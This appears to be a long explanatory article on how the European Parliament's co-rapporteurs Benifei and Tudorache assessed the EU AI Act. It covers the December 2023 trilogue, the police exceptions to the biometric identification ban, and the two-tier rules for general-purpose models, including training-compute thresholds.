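# How Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei judged the EU AI Act they negotiated

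## From Parliament's position in June 2023 to the deal of December 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems in the European Union according to the risk of their use. Two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, led the drafting of Parliament's position on the bill and then negotiated the final text with the governments of the member states. The two sides reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. An amending law of June 2026 delayed and simplified parts of it. In speeches and interviews in the year after the deal, both men explained what Parliament had won and what it had given up. Their accounts have some value as evidence because the decisive talks were held in private.

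Benifei is an Italian social democrat who headed his party's delegation in the Parliament. Rodriguez Martinez and Carnevali (2024), in *Meet the Europeans behind the world’s first AI regulation*, describe him as one of the youngest Italians ever to win a seat there. Tudorache is a Romanian liberal and former interior minister. He started out as a judge in 1997, according to *Dragoş Tudorache*, a profile by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, and he chaired Parliament's special committee on AI before taking on the Act. Parliament had two lead negotiators, called co-rapporteurs, because two of its committees shared responsibility for the Act. Benifei acted for the committee on the internal market and consumer protection, and Tudorache for the one on civil liberties, justice and home affairs.

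### How the Union makes a law

The European Commission, the Union's executive, drafts the proposal for a European law of this kind. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, each work out their own version, and the bill becomes law only when both adopt the same text. Delegations from the three institutions bargain over the differences in private meetings called trilogues. Parliament's delegation consists of the rapporteurs and "shadow" rapporteurs, who follow the bill for the other political groups. It defends the version that the full Parliament has adopted, called its negotiating mandate, and must return with a text that a majority will still vote for.

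Outsiders see little of the trilogue negotiations. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian social democrat, called EU procedures "too opaque, too confusing" in the plenary debate of 12 March 2024, according to Parliament's verbatim record. He blamed the Council and said that Parliament's meetings were public and well documented. That is fair for committee sessions, but Parliament's negotiators also took part in the trilogues, which were held behind closed doors.

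### The tiers of risk

The bill sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. Before the deal, in an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence with MEP Dragos Tudorache*, Tudorache began with "the tip of the pyramid", uses of AI that infringe people's rights so severely "that we should simply not have them at all". The Act bans these uses, which include social scoring, where people are rated by their behaviour or personal traits, and systems that manipulate people against their will.

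The tier below the bans covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or runs critical infrastructure. Their makers must assess and reduce risks, keep logs, use suitable data and make sure that a human can oversee the system. A third tier carries only transparency duties, which require that people know they are talking to a chatbot and that deepfakes are labelled. The Act places no obligations on other systems, such as spam filters or video games. The Next Web's *Inside the EU’s tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023) put the fines for using a banned application at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

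Tudorache told Rodriguez Martinez and Carnevali that the drafters had tried to keep this scheme from becoming outdated by writing the duties without reference to any particular technology and by leaving the list of high-risk uses, in the Act's Annex III, open to additions. General-purpose models fit the pyramid badly because a model that can do many things has no single use to classify, so the Act gave them separate rules.

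### From the proposal to the mandate

The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT. Parliament took longer. Its members tabled more than 3,000 amendments, and in the March 2024 debate Tudorache thanked the shadow rapporteurs for reducing them to a coherent mandate.

The two committees approved the draft mandate on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, the members had gone well beyond the Commission's text. They added bans, including on live face recognition in public places and on emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools. They put the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms on the high-risk list. They also added duties for the developers of foundation models, the large models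 behind services like ChatGPT.

The full Parliament adopted the mandate on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) had tried to restore exceptions for the police and lost, the Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Benifei said afterwards that this attempt to reopen the agreement between the groups had "totally failed" and predicted that the EPP would be constructive from then on. The first trilogue began that evening.

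Four months later Tudorache was less sanguine about his own side. In an interview on the eve of the trilogue of 24 October, which appeared in Fleming-Jones, *EU AI Act nearing agreement despite three key roadblocks*, he called the divisions over police exemptions "no secret" and said that the negotiators had to find a compromise capable of passing through Parliament. He named these stumbling blocks:

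- the exemptions that the Council wanted for law enforcement and national security, which he thought the two sides could settle as one package;
- the duties for foundation models, which neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position had contained;
- governance and enforcement, including the level of fines, where Parliament had gone further than both.

He was less worried about a fourth issue, the test for deciding which systems count as high-risk, because the technical teams were getting closer to agreement. He said none of the institutions could negotiate from red lines: "there has to be give and take." He hoped to finish in one more meeting, in mid-November.

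That proved optimistic. On 15 November Benifei was still telling a privacy congress that Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights, but he added, as reported in Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*, "We want an agreement, we feel the urgency." The remark describes Parliament's position rather well, including its weakness, because it told the other side that Parliament was in a hurry.

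### The last trilogue, 6 to 8 December 2023

Minutes before the last trilogue opened, Benifei spoke of "moderate optimism" at an event held by the news site Eunews. He said he was already prepared to grant the Council some exceptions for security if they came with "independent supervision so that the state does not control itself". Eunews (2023) reported his remarks the next day, when the talks had run for 22 hours without a deal.

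That first session lasted from about 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December until 1 p.m. on Thursday. It produced a provisional agreement on general-purpose models, over the objections of France, Germany and Italy. At 5:30 in the morning, Parliament's side spoke of an impasse and expected an adjournment, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *Europe Puts Stake in the Ground With First Pact to Regulate AI* (2023) reports that negotiators dozed off and used a coffee machine until it broke.

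The second session covered the bans and the exceptions for police and national security. It ran from nine on Friday morning until shortly before midnight. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, the two delegations spent much of the day studying proposals in separate rooms. Eunews had reported during the break that Parliament's team was under pressure to accept almost all of the Council's position on policing.

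Accounts of the trilogue's total length differ. ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023) gave 36 hours. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, said 37 hours in his statement that night, *The European AI Act is here!* (2023), and 38 in the March debate, where he called it the longest trilogue in the Union's history. The session times add up to roughly 37 hours.

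Editorji's *EU strikes deal on landmark AI law* noted that there was no real deadline, but that senior EU figures were desperate for a deal before the end of the year. European elections were due in June 2024, and a bill still open by then would have been left to a new Parliament and a new Commission. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who covered the talks for Euractiv, spoke in Hendrix (2023), *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, of "very high political pressure", partly because of the law's international standing. French and German ministers had asked that week for more time. Bertuzzi took this as a sign that they did not want the law at all, since such requests usually serve to derail a bill. According to Bloomberg Law's sources, Breton wanted to keep going because lobbyists could regroup during a long weekend break.

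AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, sharply criticised the pace. In *AI Act drama*, a statement issued during the Thursday break, it said that an afternoon, a night and a morning of talks had left the participants in no state to decide on any legal norm, least of all one protecting people's rights. The negotiators had some twenty hours between the two sessions and settled the bans only in the second, which weakens the complaint a little. But that session ran for almost fifteen hours, and Bertuzzi found some of his sources so exhausted that they could no longer recall what they had discussed half a day earlier. Kim van Sparrentak, who took part for the Greens, told the plenary in March that the 38 hours had been "ridiculous". Kateřina Konečná, speaking for The Left, objected to the haste itself and hoped that the next Parliament would not let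 anyone push it into a deal at any price for the sake of being first.

Agence Europe wrote that Parliament's approach to models seemed to have prevailed in the deal, while security was a "victory for the EU Council".

The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. According to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), this ended fears that Germany, France and Italy might still block it. Parliament's two committees approved it on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, and the plenary on 13 March by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. The compromise received 24 more votes in favour and 18 more against than the mandate of June 2023, with far fewer abstentions. According to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, the text still needed a last check by lawyer-linguists and the Council's formal endorsement. The Council adopted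 the Act on 21 May.

### What the two men said, and when

Benifei gave his first verdict by text message late on 8 December, when the Associated Press asked him whether the deal included everything he wanted. "It's very very good," he wrote. "Obviously we had to accept some compromises but overall very good." Michigan Public published the AP report as *Europe reaches a deal on the world's first comprehensive AI rules* (2023).

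After midnight he and Tudorache appeared at a press conference with Breton and Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who had led the talks for the Council. The Irish Times' *EU agrees ‘historic’ deal with world’s first laws to regulate AI* (2023) reported that Benifei said there that Parliament had pursued one objective, an AI sector that respects fundamental rights and earns trust. In the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, he credited Parliament's "resilience", and Tudorache promised "strong safeguards" against abuses of technology by public authorities. Artigas told the journalists that the text had no loopholes, which the digital rights group Access Now rejected within days. Nobody outside the talks could yet check these claims because, as Bertuzzi pointed out, no consolidated text existed and some articles had no agreed wording.

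The text was available by the plenary debate of 12 March 2024, but the two men were there as advocates, asking Parliament to pass their bill the next day. Benifei, speaking in Italian, said that Parliament had obtained a lot because its team had known how to stay united. Tudorache closed the debate by asking whether they had balanced protection and innovation, whether citizens had the right safeguards, and whether the law would keep up with the technology. The negotiators had faced these questions for three years. He said, "To all of these questions, I have one answer: absolutely, yes."

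Colleagues were more reserved. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green, called the law weaker than the one Parliament had wished for, though much better than none. Svenja Hahn, from Tudorache's group, would have liked more enthusiasm for innovation and stronger civil rights. Van Sparrentak supported Benifei's point about unity, confirming that members "from left to right" had bridged their differences and held out together against heavy lobbying. But they were less united on police powers, where the EPP had wanted exceptions close to those the Council was asking for, and Parliament gave the most ground there. This still fits Benifei's explanation, since the team won more where it agreed.

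At a press conference after the vote on 13 March, Benifei said that the text "very much reflects the priorities of the European Parliament" (Baccini, 2024, *Innovation, transparency, and risk*). Two days later, in a long interview with the same reporter (Baccini, 2024, *Benifei*), he described the outcome on police use of biometric cameras as "a victory for Parliament" but conceded that it was not the total ban Parliament had voted for. He separated gains from losses more clearly here than in any of his other statements, perhaps because the vote was over and the questions were specific.

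Tudorache gave IAPP an online interview that same day, *The EU AI Act's future regulatory landscape and organizational compliance efforts* (2024), for people whose job is to comply with the law. On 19 March both men appeared on the Euronews podcast by Rodriguez Martinez and Carnevali, where they explained their method more than they judged the result. Benifei said the law was meant to build trust, not to stifle innovation.

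The later statements are Tudorache's alone. Romania Insider's *Romanian member of the European Parliament spearheading EU’s regulation of AI* reported that MIT Technology Review interviewed him in April 2024 and ranked him among the most important players in European AI policy. On 5 June he gave a keynote in the closing session of an IAPP conference, *Dragoș Tudorache on the passage of the EU AI Act* (2024). After leaving Parliament he returned to CSIS, the Washington think tank, for the podcast *The European Perspective on AI Governance with Dragoș Tudorache*. By then he was discussing the timetable for applying the Act, the future of the Commission's new AI Office and the electricity that AI consumes, rather than the trilogue.

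## Biometric surveillance: from a total ban to a ban with exceptions

Benifei claimed "a victory for Parliament" in the main dispute of the last trilogue's second session, which was over whether the police may use AI to recognise people in public places. The Act's term for this is remote biometric identification, in which software compares faces on camera with those in a database and reports a match. Identification is "real-time" if this happens at once or after a short delay, and "post" if the police run the comparison later on recordings. Opponents call live systems mass surveillance because they have to scan everyone who walks past to find one person.

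### Four versions of the ban

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained few prohibitions. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), they covered subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, certain kinds of social scoring and certain police uses of live identification. The ban on live identification had three exceptions.

Parliament removed the exceptions. The EPP's failed amendment of June 2023 would have allowed live identification to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso (2023), in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, reported that members upheld the full ban by 335 votes to 235. The ban had much narrower support than the mandate as a whole.

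Tudorache defended the ban at the time. He said Parliament had gone further than the Commission "by taking away the exclusions for law enforcement", and that the police could still use the technology after a serious crime, with a court's permission. Pingen (2023) explained in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* that the mandate prohibited any other identification from recordings.

The Council wanted more exceptions and fewer bans. During the last trilogue it presented a paper called "Prohibitions – final deal". Henning published the text in *The Member States' Wish List* and found most of the demands close to the Council's original position.

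| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Council's paper, December 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Ban with three exceptions | Full ban | Ban with three exceptions | Ban with three exceptions |
| Identification from recordings | No ban | Ban, except for serious crimes with a court's approval | No ban; police notify the authorities | No ban; police need approval in many cases |
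| Emotion recognition | No ban | Ban in policing, border control, work and education | Ban at work and in education | Ban at work and in education |
| Sorting people by sensitive traits | No ban | Ban | Ban, unless the trait has a direct link to a crime or threat | Ban, with an exception for police datasets |
| Predicting crimes by individuals | No ban | Ban | Ban on investigating someone solely because of a prediction | Ban on predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
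| Scraping faces for databases | No ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |

### What Article 5 allows the police to do

In the text that the Council of the EU adopted in May 2024, Article 5 bans live identification for law enforcement in any place open to the public, including private property. The police may use it only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
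- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a person suspected of a crime listed in Annex II, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The European Commission's *Annex II* page lists 16 crimes, among them terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and sabotage. The Council's paper had also included computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods, for a total of 19. The Commission's original proposal covered the 32 offences in the law on European arrest warrants, with a three-year sentence threshold. Some of the remaining entries are still broad. The list does not further define "environmental crime" or participation in a criminal organisation involved in any of the other offences.

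Police can use live identification under these exceptions only after their member state passes a national law that specifies the purposes and crimes for which they may use it. A member state can allow fewer purposes than the Act does, or none.

The police force must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. It may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person it is looking for, within limits of time and place. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. That body must find, based on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate.

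In an urgent case the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and all results. They may also delay the registration, but not the impact assessment. Parliament gained something on both points, since the Council's paper would have given the police 48 hours and let them postpone the assessment as well.

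The police must report each use to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. Both authorities send annual reports to the Commission, which publishes overall figures. A match alone cannot justify a decision that harms someone's legal position.

Article 26 separately governs identification from recordings. Police searching for a suspect or a convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it to first identify a possible suspect, provided they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This is a large exception, since identifying an unknown person in security camera footage is an obvious reason to use such software. Untargeted searches, with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, the threat of an offence or a missing person, are illegal.

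The rule for recordings has no list of crimes and no minimum sentence. Henning, going by the first reports of the deal, had expected a restriction to people convicted or suspected of a *serious* crime, but the adopted rule omits the word "serious". Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, noticed the change before the vote and warned in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that the publicly announced limit had been dropped. Parliament still got more than the Council had offered, because the Council's paper required the police only to notify the authorities that they were using such a system.

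### Was Tudorache readier to concede?

The two negotiators took much the same line in public. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports that during the trilogues Tudorache said Parliament's position had not changed, and Benifei said it "can't concede too much on law enforcement". As the talks neared their end, Benifei also co-hosted a meeting with 20 campaign groups in favour of a strong ban, according to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*.

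According to press accounts, Tudorache and Benifei split over the Council's demands during the last trilogue. Henning, drawing on reporting by Euractiv, wrote that Tudorache seemed to have supported the demands "at least temporarily". Iratxe García Pérez, who led Benifei's own group in Parliament, apparently supported them too. Her party governed Spain, which was negotiating for the Council. Benifei opposed them. Parliament's team eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more prohibitions.

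This account is second-hand, and Henning hedged it, but it is plausible given Tudorache's remarks in October about settling the police exemptions as one package. Tudorache and Benifei probably differed only in degree, since Benifei himself had been ready to grant exceptions under independent supervision before the final session began.

### The negotiators' claims and the wording

In March 2024 Benifei told Baccini that the final text was much stricter than the Commission's, close to Parliament's position and "very far from the wishes of the Council". The shorter list of crimes and the higher threshold support his comparison with the Commission. But at least on live identification, the final text is not far from the Council's paper, which has the same three kinds of purpose and the same four-year threshold, often in the same words. However, a note in the paper attributes that passage to "multiple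 discussions and input with co-legislators", so the governments may have moved some way towards Parliament before they wrote it.

Benifei described the terrorism exception too narrowly. He said that it "can never be used preemptively" and that an attack must already have happened or, in a very few cases, be certain and imminent. But the Act includes the exception to prevent attacks, and the threat need only be "genuine and foreseeable"; the word "imminent" applies only to other threats to life and safety. He argued that the case law of the EU's Court of Justice defines a terrorist threat narrowly. Judges may well read the exception that way, but it would still cover attacks that haven't happened yet. His claim that the police cannot use the cameras to look for potential terrorists was better supported, because they must be looking for a particular person before they switch the system on.

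Benifei also said that only a magistrate can activate the exceptions. The Act allows an independent administrative authority to do so as well, which is a looser safeguard than in the Council's paper, where only courts were mentioned. He also spoke of "immediate notification" and supervision by the data protection authority. The Act does require that authority to be notified of each use, which the Council's paper had not provided for, but Article 5 sets no deadline and leaves the details to national rules.

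On crime prediction, Benifei told the plenary in Italian that an algorithm will not be able to predict whether a specific person will commit a crime, in violation of the presumption of innocence (European Parliament, *Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2024). The ban is much narrower than that, because it covers only predictions based *solely* on profiling or personality traits and exempts tools that support a human assessment already grounded in facts linked to a crime. Software that adds other information to a profile, such as past offences, can remain legal as a high-risk system. Van Sparrentak was more accurate in the same debate, promising that nobody would again be classified as a criminal "purely based on a calculation". The Act does go further than the Council's paper, which would have banned only the opening of an investigation based on a prediction.

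Tudorache's claim was the least accurate. In his closing speech he told members that Parliament had added prohibitions in several areas, among them "migration or border management". Article 5 contains no prohibition specific to migration or borders. Its general bans, such as the one on face scraping, apply to border authorities, and the high-risk list includes several migration uses, so he may have confused prohibitions with high-risk rules. Earlier in the debate, two speakers from opposite ends of the chamber had described the outcome correctly. Cornelia Ernst of The Left deplored the lack of bans in migration and border control. Jean-Lin Lacapelle of the far-right ID group was pleased that Parliament's left had failed to ban forecasting of irregular border crossings.

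### Other gains and concessions

Three bans that the Commission had not proposed survived the talks. The first prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Benifei listed it among Parliament's achievements, and it probably would not exist without Parliament. But its scope follows the Council's wording almost exactly. Parliament had wanted the ban to cover police and border guards too, but they may still use such systems.

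Parliament did better on biometric categorisation, in which software deduces someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation from their face or body. The Council had wanted to permit this where the trait was directly linked to a crime or threat, and gave religiously and politically motivated crimes as examples. The Act has no such exception, though it lets the police label and filter biometric data. Parliament's list of traits included gender and citizenship status, according to Pingen, but the final list does not.

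The final Act kept the full ban on building face databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or security footage, with no exception for the police.

The largest concession lies outside Article 5. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it, including private companies. This exemption is broader than the one in the Council's paper, where the corresponding sentence covered only military and defence purposes and a general clause next to it protected national governments' powers over national security.

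Police, migration and border authorities also register their high-risk systems in a closed section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations* sets out campaigners' earlier demands that these authorities have the same duty to register as other users and that the Act cover national security, which the final text exempts.

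### The case against the exceptions

Some critics thought no conditions, including the deadlines and authorisations in Article 5, could make remote biometric identification acceptable. Amnesty International (2023) welcomed Parliament's ban on the day of the June vote and argued that "no fixes, technical or otherwise" could make the technology compatible with human rights law. In November 2023 Amnesty, AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, joined others in a letter, *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (ENAR, 2023), urging EU governments not to turn the law into an enabler of "mass and discriminatory surveillance".

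AlgorithmWatch was a little more measured after the deal. Angela Müller, its head of policy, told Henning that the member states seemed to have supported "some of the most foolish systems" imaginable. She acknowledged that the compromise had more prohibitions than the Commission's proposal, but saw loopholes in the details.

Patrick Breyer told the plenary that the Act meticulously regulates how to introduce a surveillance state instead of protecting people from one. He described live identification as "one person sought, everyone watched". In a statement on the vote, he added that the trilogues had "completely changed" Parliament's position. Ernst objected that a long list of exceptions had hollowed out the ban.

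Table.Media reported that Svenja Hahn, who had negotiated for Tudorache's group, opposed the biometric compromise in January 2024. By March she defended part of it, saying that Parliament had failed to get the member states to accept a ban but had set important legal hurdles and improved on the Commission's proposal.

Clara Ponsatí, a Catalan independent, raised the most awkward objection. She said that Spain had spied on Catalan politicians with the Pegasus spyware and that the EU institutions had been indifferent, and she asked why anyone should believe that governments would use these exceptions in good faith. The safeguards do depend heavily on national bodies, because each country writes its own authorisation law and appoints the authorities that apply it. Benifei answered in his interview with Baccini that abuses are always possible but would be recognisable as abuses, and that the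 courts could stop them, which is reasonable where the courts are independent.

Lagodinsky compared the Act with having no law at all. He told the plenary that he would have loved a complete ban, but that indiscriminate mass surveillance was "no more possible" and Parliament had secured new bans and a fundamental rights assessment. Breyer compared the Act with the June 2023 mandate, and by that standard Parliament clearly lost ground. Lagodinsky's comparison seems the fairer way to judge the negotiators, since the Council would never have accepted the mandate as it stood. Even by that standard, Benifei's word "victory" is not a good description of what happened to live identification.

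### The bans since February 2025

The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published its interpretation of them, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and versions in all the EU's languages followed only on 29 July. The bans became enforceable on 2 August.

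About a year after the bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action over a prohibited practice. It described enforcement power as highly scattered, with several authorities responsible even within a single country.

This makes Benifei's prediction about Italy hard to check. He told Baccini that Matteo Piantedosi, the interior minister, had started experimenting with live biometric cameras and "predictive justice", and that "they will have to stop". The Act only partly requires that. Since February 2025 the Italian police have needed a national law for any live identification, and they may use it only for the three permitted purposes. But Italy can pass such a law, and the police can still use prediction tools that rely on more than profiling. No enforcement has been announced, but that doesn't prove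 the experiments ended.

Hungary has tested the ban more openly. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that prohibits assemblies such as the Budapest Pride march and lets the police use face recognition to identify people who attend anyway. Attendance is a minor offence punishable by a fine. It is not among the 16 crimes in Annex II and falls far below the four-year threshold, so Article 5 rules out live identification of attendees. But the ban does not cover post identification, in which the police photograph a crowd and look for matches days later. To prevent evasion, the Act counts "limited short delays" as real-time, but it does not say how long a short delay can be.

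The rule for recordings might have closed the gap, as it forbids searches that have no link to a criminal offence. But it is one of the duties for high-risk systems, which the amending law of 2026 postponed. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* mentions the deferred dates alongside two new prohibitions, one of them aimed at "nudifier" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people. In late 2026 the ban on live identification is therefore in force with its three exceptions, but the Act's rule on recordings does not yet apply to the police.

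## General-purpose AI models: from duties for all to two tiers

Parliament had a stronger claim to success on general-purpose AI models, which the Commission's April 2021 proposal had left out. The proposal placed most duties on whoever sold a system for a sensitive purpose, and ChatGPT was not released until nineteen months later.

Bertuzzi, the journalist who followed the talks, told Hendrix that Parliament introduced a strong regime for foundation models. Its members had come to believe, partly through discussions with Stanford researchers, that the law should cover the model as well as the finished application. There was also a practical reason to cover the model, since a small company that builds a recruitment tool on another firm's model can't see how that firm trained it and can hardly meet its own duties without the developer's help.

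The mandate of June 2023 would have required developers of all foundation models, whatever their size, to test their models, reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and register each model in an EU database before release. Developers of generative models would also have had to guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training.

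### The objections of November 2023

By the autumn the negotiators were moving towards a tiered scheme, with the heavier duties only for the most powerful models. Then, on Friday 10 November, France and Germany asked for the planned rules on foundation models to be withdrawn. IAPP reported that they argued the rules would harm European companies such as the French start-up Mistral. Parliament's team ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German EPP member Axel Voss, said that as they left the room he would have put the chance of the Act passing at "0% or 10%", but by the following Wednesday he was back to 50%.

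About a week later, Italy joined the two countries in a paper proposing that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct and publish "model cards" with basic information about each model, with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. This was close to the logic of the Commission's original proposal, but it would have left companies further down the supply chain responsible for models they could not inspect.

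At a privacy congress that month, Tudorache called foundation models the "most difficult" issue in the talks and said there were "strong forces at play". He wanted neither to under-regulate nor to over-regulate the models. Benifei suggested leaving some details out of the text, perhaps for the future AI Office to settle. Though he was speaking about governance, the final rules on models work in much the same way, and he later protested at how the details turned out.

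Bertuzzi thought that Mistral had lobbied more effectively than the American companies. He told Hendrix that big tech had such a bad reputation in Brussels that its lobbying tended to unite politicians against it. One of Mistral's co-founders had been a French state secretary and had direct access to President Macron. Bertuzzi thought that a company that can shape a government's position has "the most powerful lobbying you can have".

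### The two tiers

Negotiators settled the matter in the first session of the last trilogue. Every provider of a general-purpose model now has basic duties, and a second set applies only to models with "systemic risk".

| Duty | Ordinary models | Open-source models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
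| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The text that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 contains a narrow open-source exemption. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and information about its architecture and use. Providers that qualify are exempt from the paperwork in the first row of the table. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, presumably because a provider cannot recall a dangerous model after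 thousands of people have downloaded it.

One of the two ways a model can enter the upper tier under Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) is by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. The provider must then notify the Commission but can argue that its model is an exception.

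The second way is a decision by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A model below the threshold can therefore still face the extra duties. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold.

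### How to estimate training compute

A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

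Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the provider would have to notify the Commission. The Act counts cumulative computation, so further training can also bring a model above the threshold.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, is well above the threshold. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) estimates its training compute at roughly 4 × 10²⁵, using the same formula and 15 trillion tokens. Anyone can download the model, but it is too large for the open-source exemption.

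### What the negotiators claimed

In his closing speech on 12 March 2024, Benifei named the safety of the most powerful models as an issue on which the negotiators had held firm, according to the European Parliament's record. In the same debate, Breton called the rules for general-purpose models an initiative of Parliament, its rapporteurs and its shadow rapporteurs, and said that an AI law without those rules would not have been effective. His statement is useful support for Benifei because the Commission had left such rules out of its own proposal. The European Parliament's research service more cautiously attributes the chapter to both Parliament and the Council, which is fair because they negotiated the text together.

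Benifei's claim holds if the alternative was the Franco-German-Italian paper, in which three of the largest member states asked for self-regulation, because Parliament got binding duties with fines. The claim is weaker when the Act is compared with the mandate. Van Sparrentak told the plenary that she regretted the lack of binding environmental standards and would have made developers test every large language model and image generator "instead of only the largest ones". Limiting the tests to the largest models was the main concession. Developers of smaller models must document their work, but the Act does not make them test for risks to health, rights or democracy.

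Three days after the debate, Baccini asked Benifei about Mistral, which had recently announced a partnership with Microsoft. Benifei said people needed to understand better why Mistral had been asking for looser rules to help new European developers while it had an agreement in place. Perhaps, he said, "there were other interests behind this kind of pressure". He offered no proof. He accepted that the lobbying was legitimate but objected to what he saw as a lack of candour. The French government had presented Mistral as a European challenger to the American giants, and the deal made that argument harder to accept.

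He also said the pressure "had no effect" on the final text. That is too strong, because the duty to assess and reduce risks went from covering all foundation models to covering only the largest, though other governments and companies had wanted this too. But the threshold did not clearly exempt Mistral. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that training Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and that training its successor took 2.1 × 10²⁵. Both estimates are rough, and the first is too close to the threshold to show whether the model exceeded it.

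Tudorache told the plenary that Parliament had to prepare for artificial general intelligence, which he described as AI more intelligent than a human being. He said it would raise ethical, moral and "even existential" questions. "We have in the act a first answer to those questions," he said, adding that governance must be ready for further leaps. The Act never mentions artificial general intelligence, but its recitals include problems of human control among the possible systemic risks. "A first answer" describes that fairly, and is more careful than the "absolutely, yes" with which he closed the debate.

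### Copyright and training data

At a press briefing before the vote, Tudorache said that lawmakers had also faced heavy lobbying against transparency about copyrighted material, a duty that applies to every model (Digiday, *European Parliament passes landmark AI legislation with AI Act vote*). He defended disclosure as "the only way to give effect to the rights of authors", who could not otherwise know whether a developer had trained a model on their work.

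The argument is sound, but the Act only partly puts it into practice. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, but it need not list individual works. In its July 2025 template, the Commission asks them to name large datasets and the most heavily used websites, so a novelist may learn that a developer copied from a certain site but not whether it copied her book.

Benifei told the plenary that Parliament had ended the use of protected content without safeguards for its owners. The Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting copyright law, including authors' right to opt out of data mining, but it does not make developers pay authors or ask permission from those who have not opted out.

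He similarly promised that devices would be able to recognise deepfakes through an invisible watermark. Since 2 August 2026, providers of new systems have had to add machine-readable marks to generated content. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

### The fight over the code of practice

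The Act sets out the duties for models in general terms and leaves the details to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that declines must show another way that it complies with the law. The Commission chose independent experts to write the code, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025).

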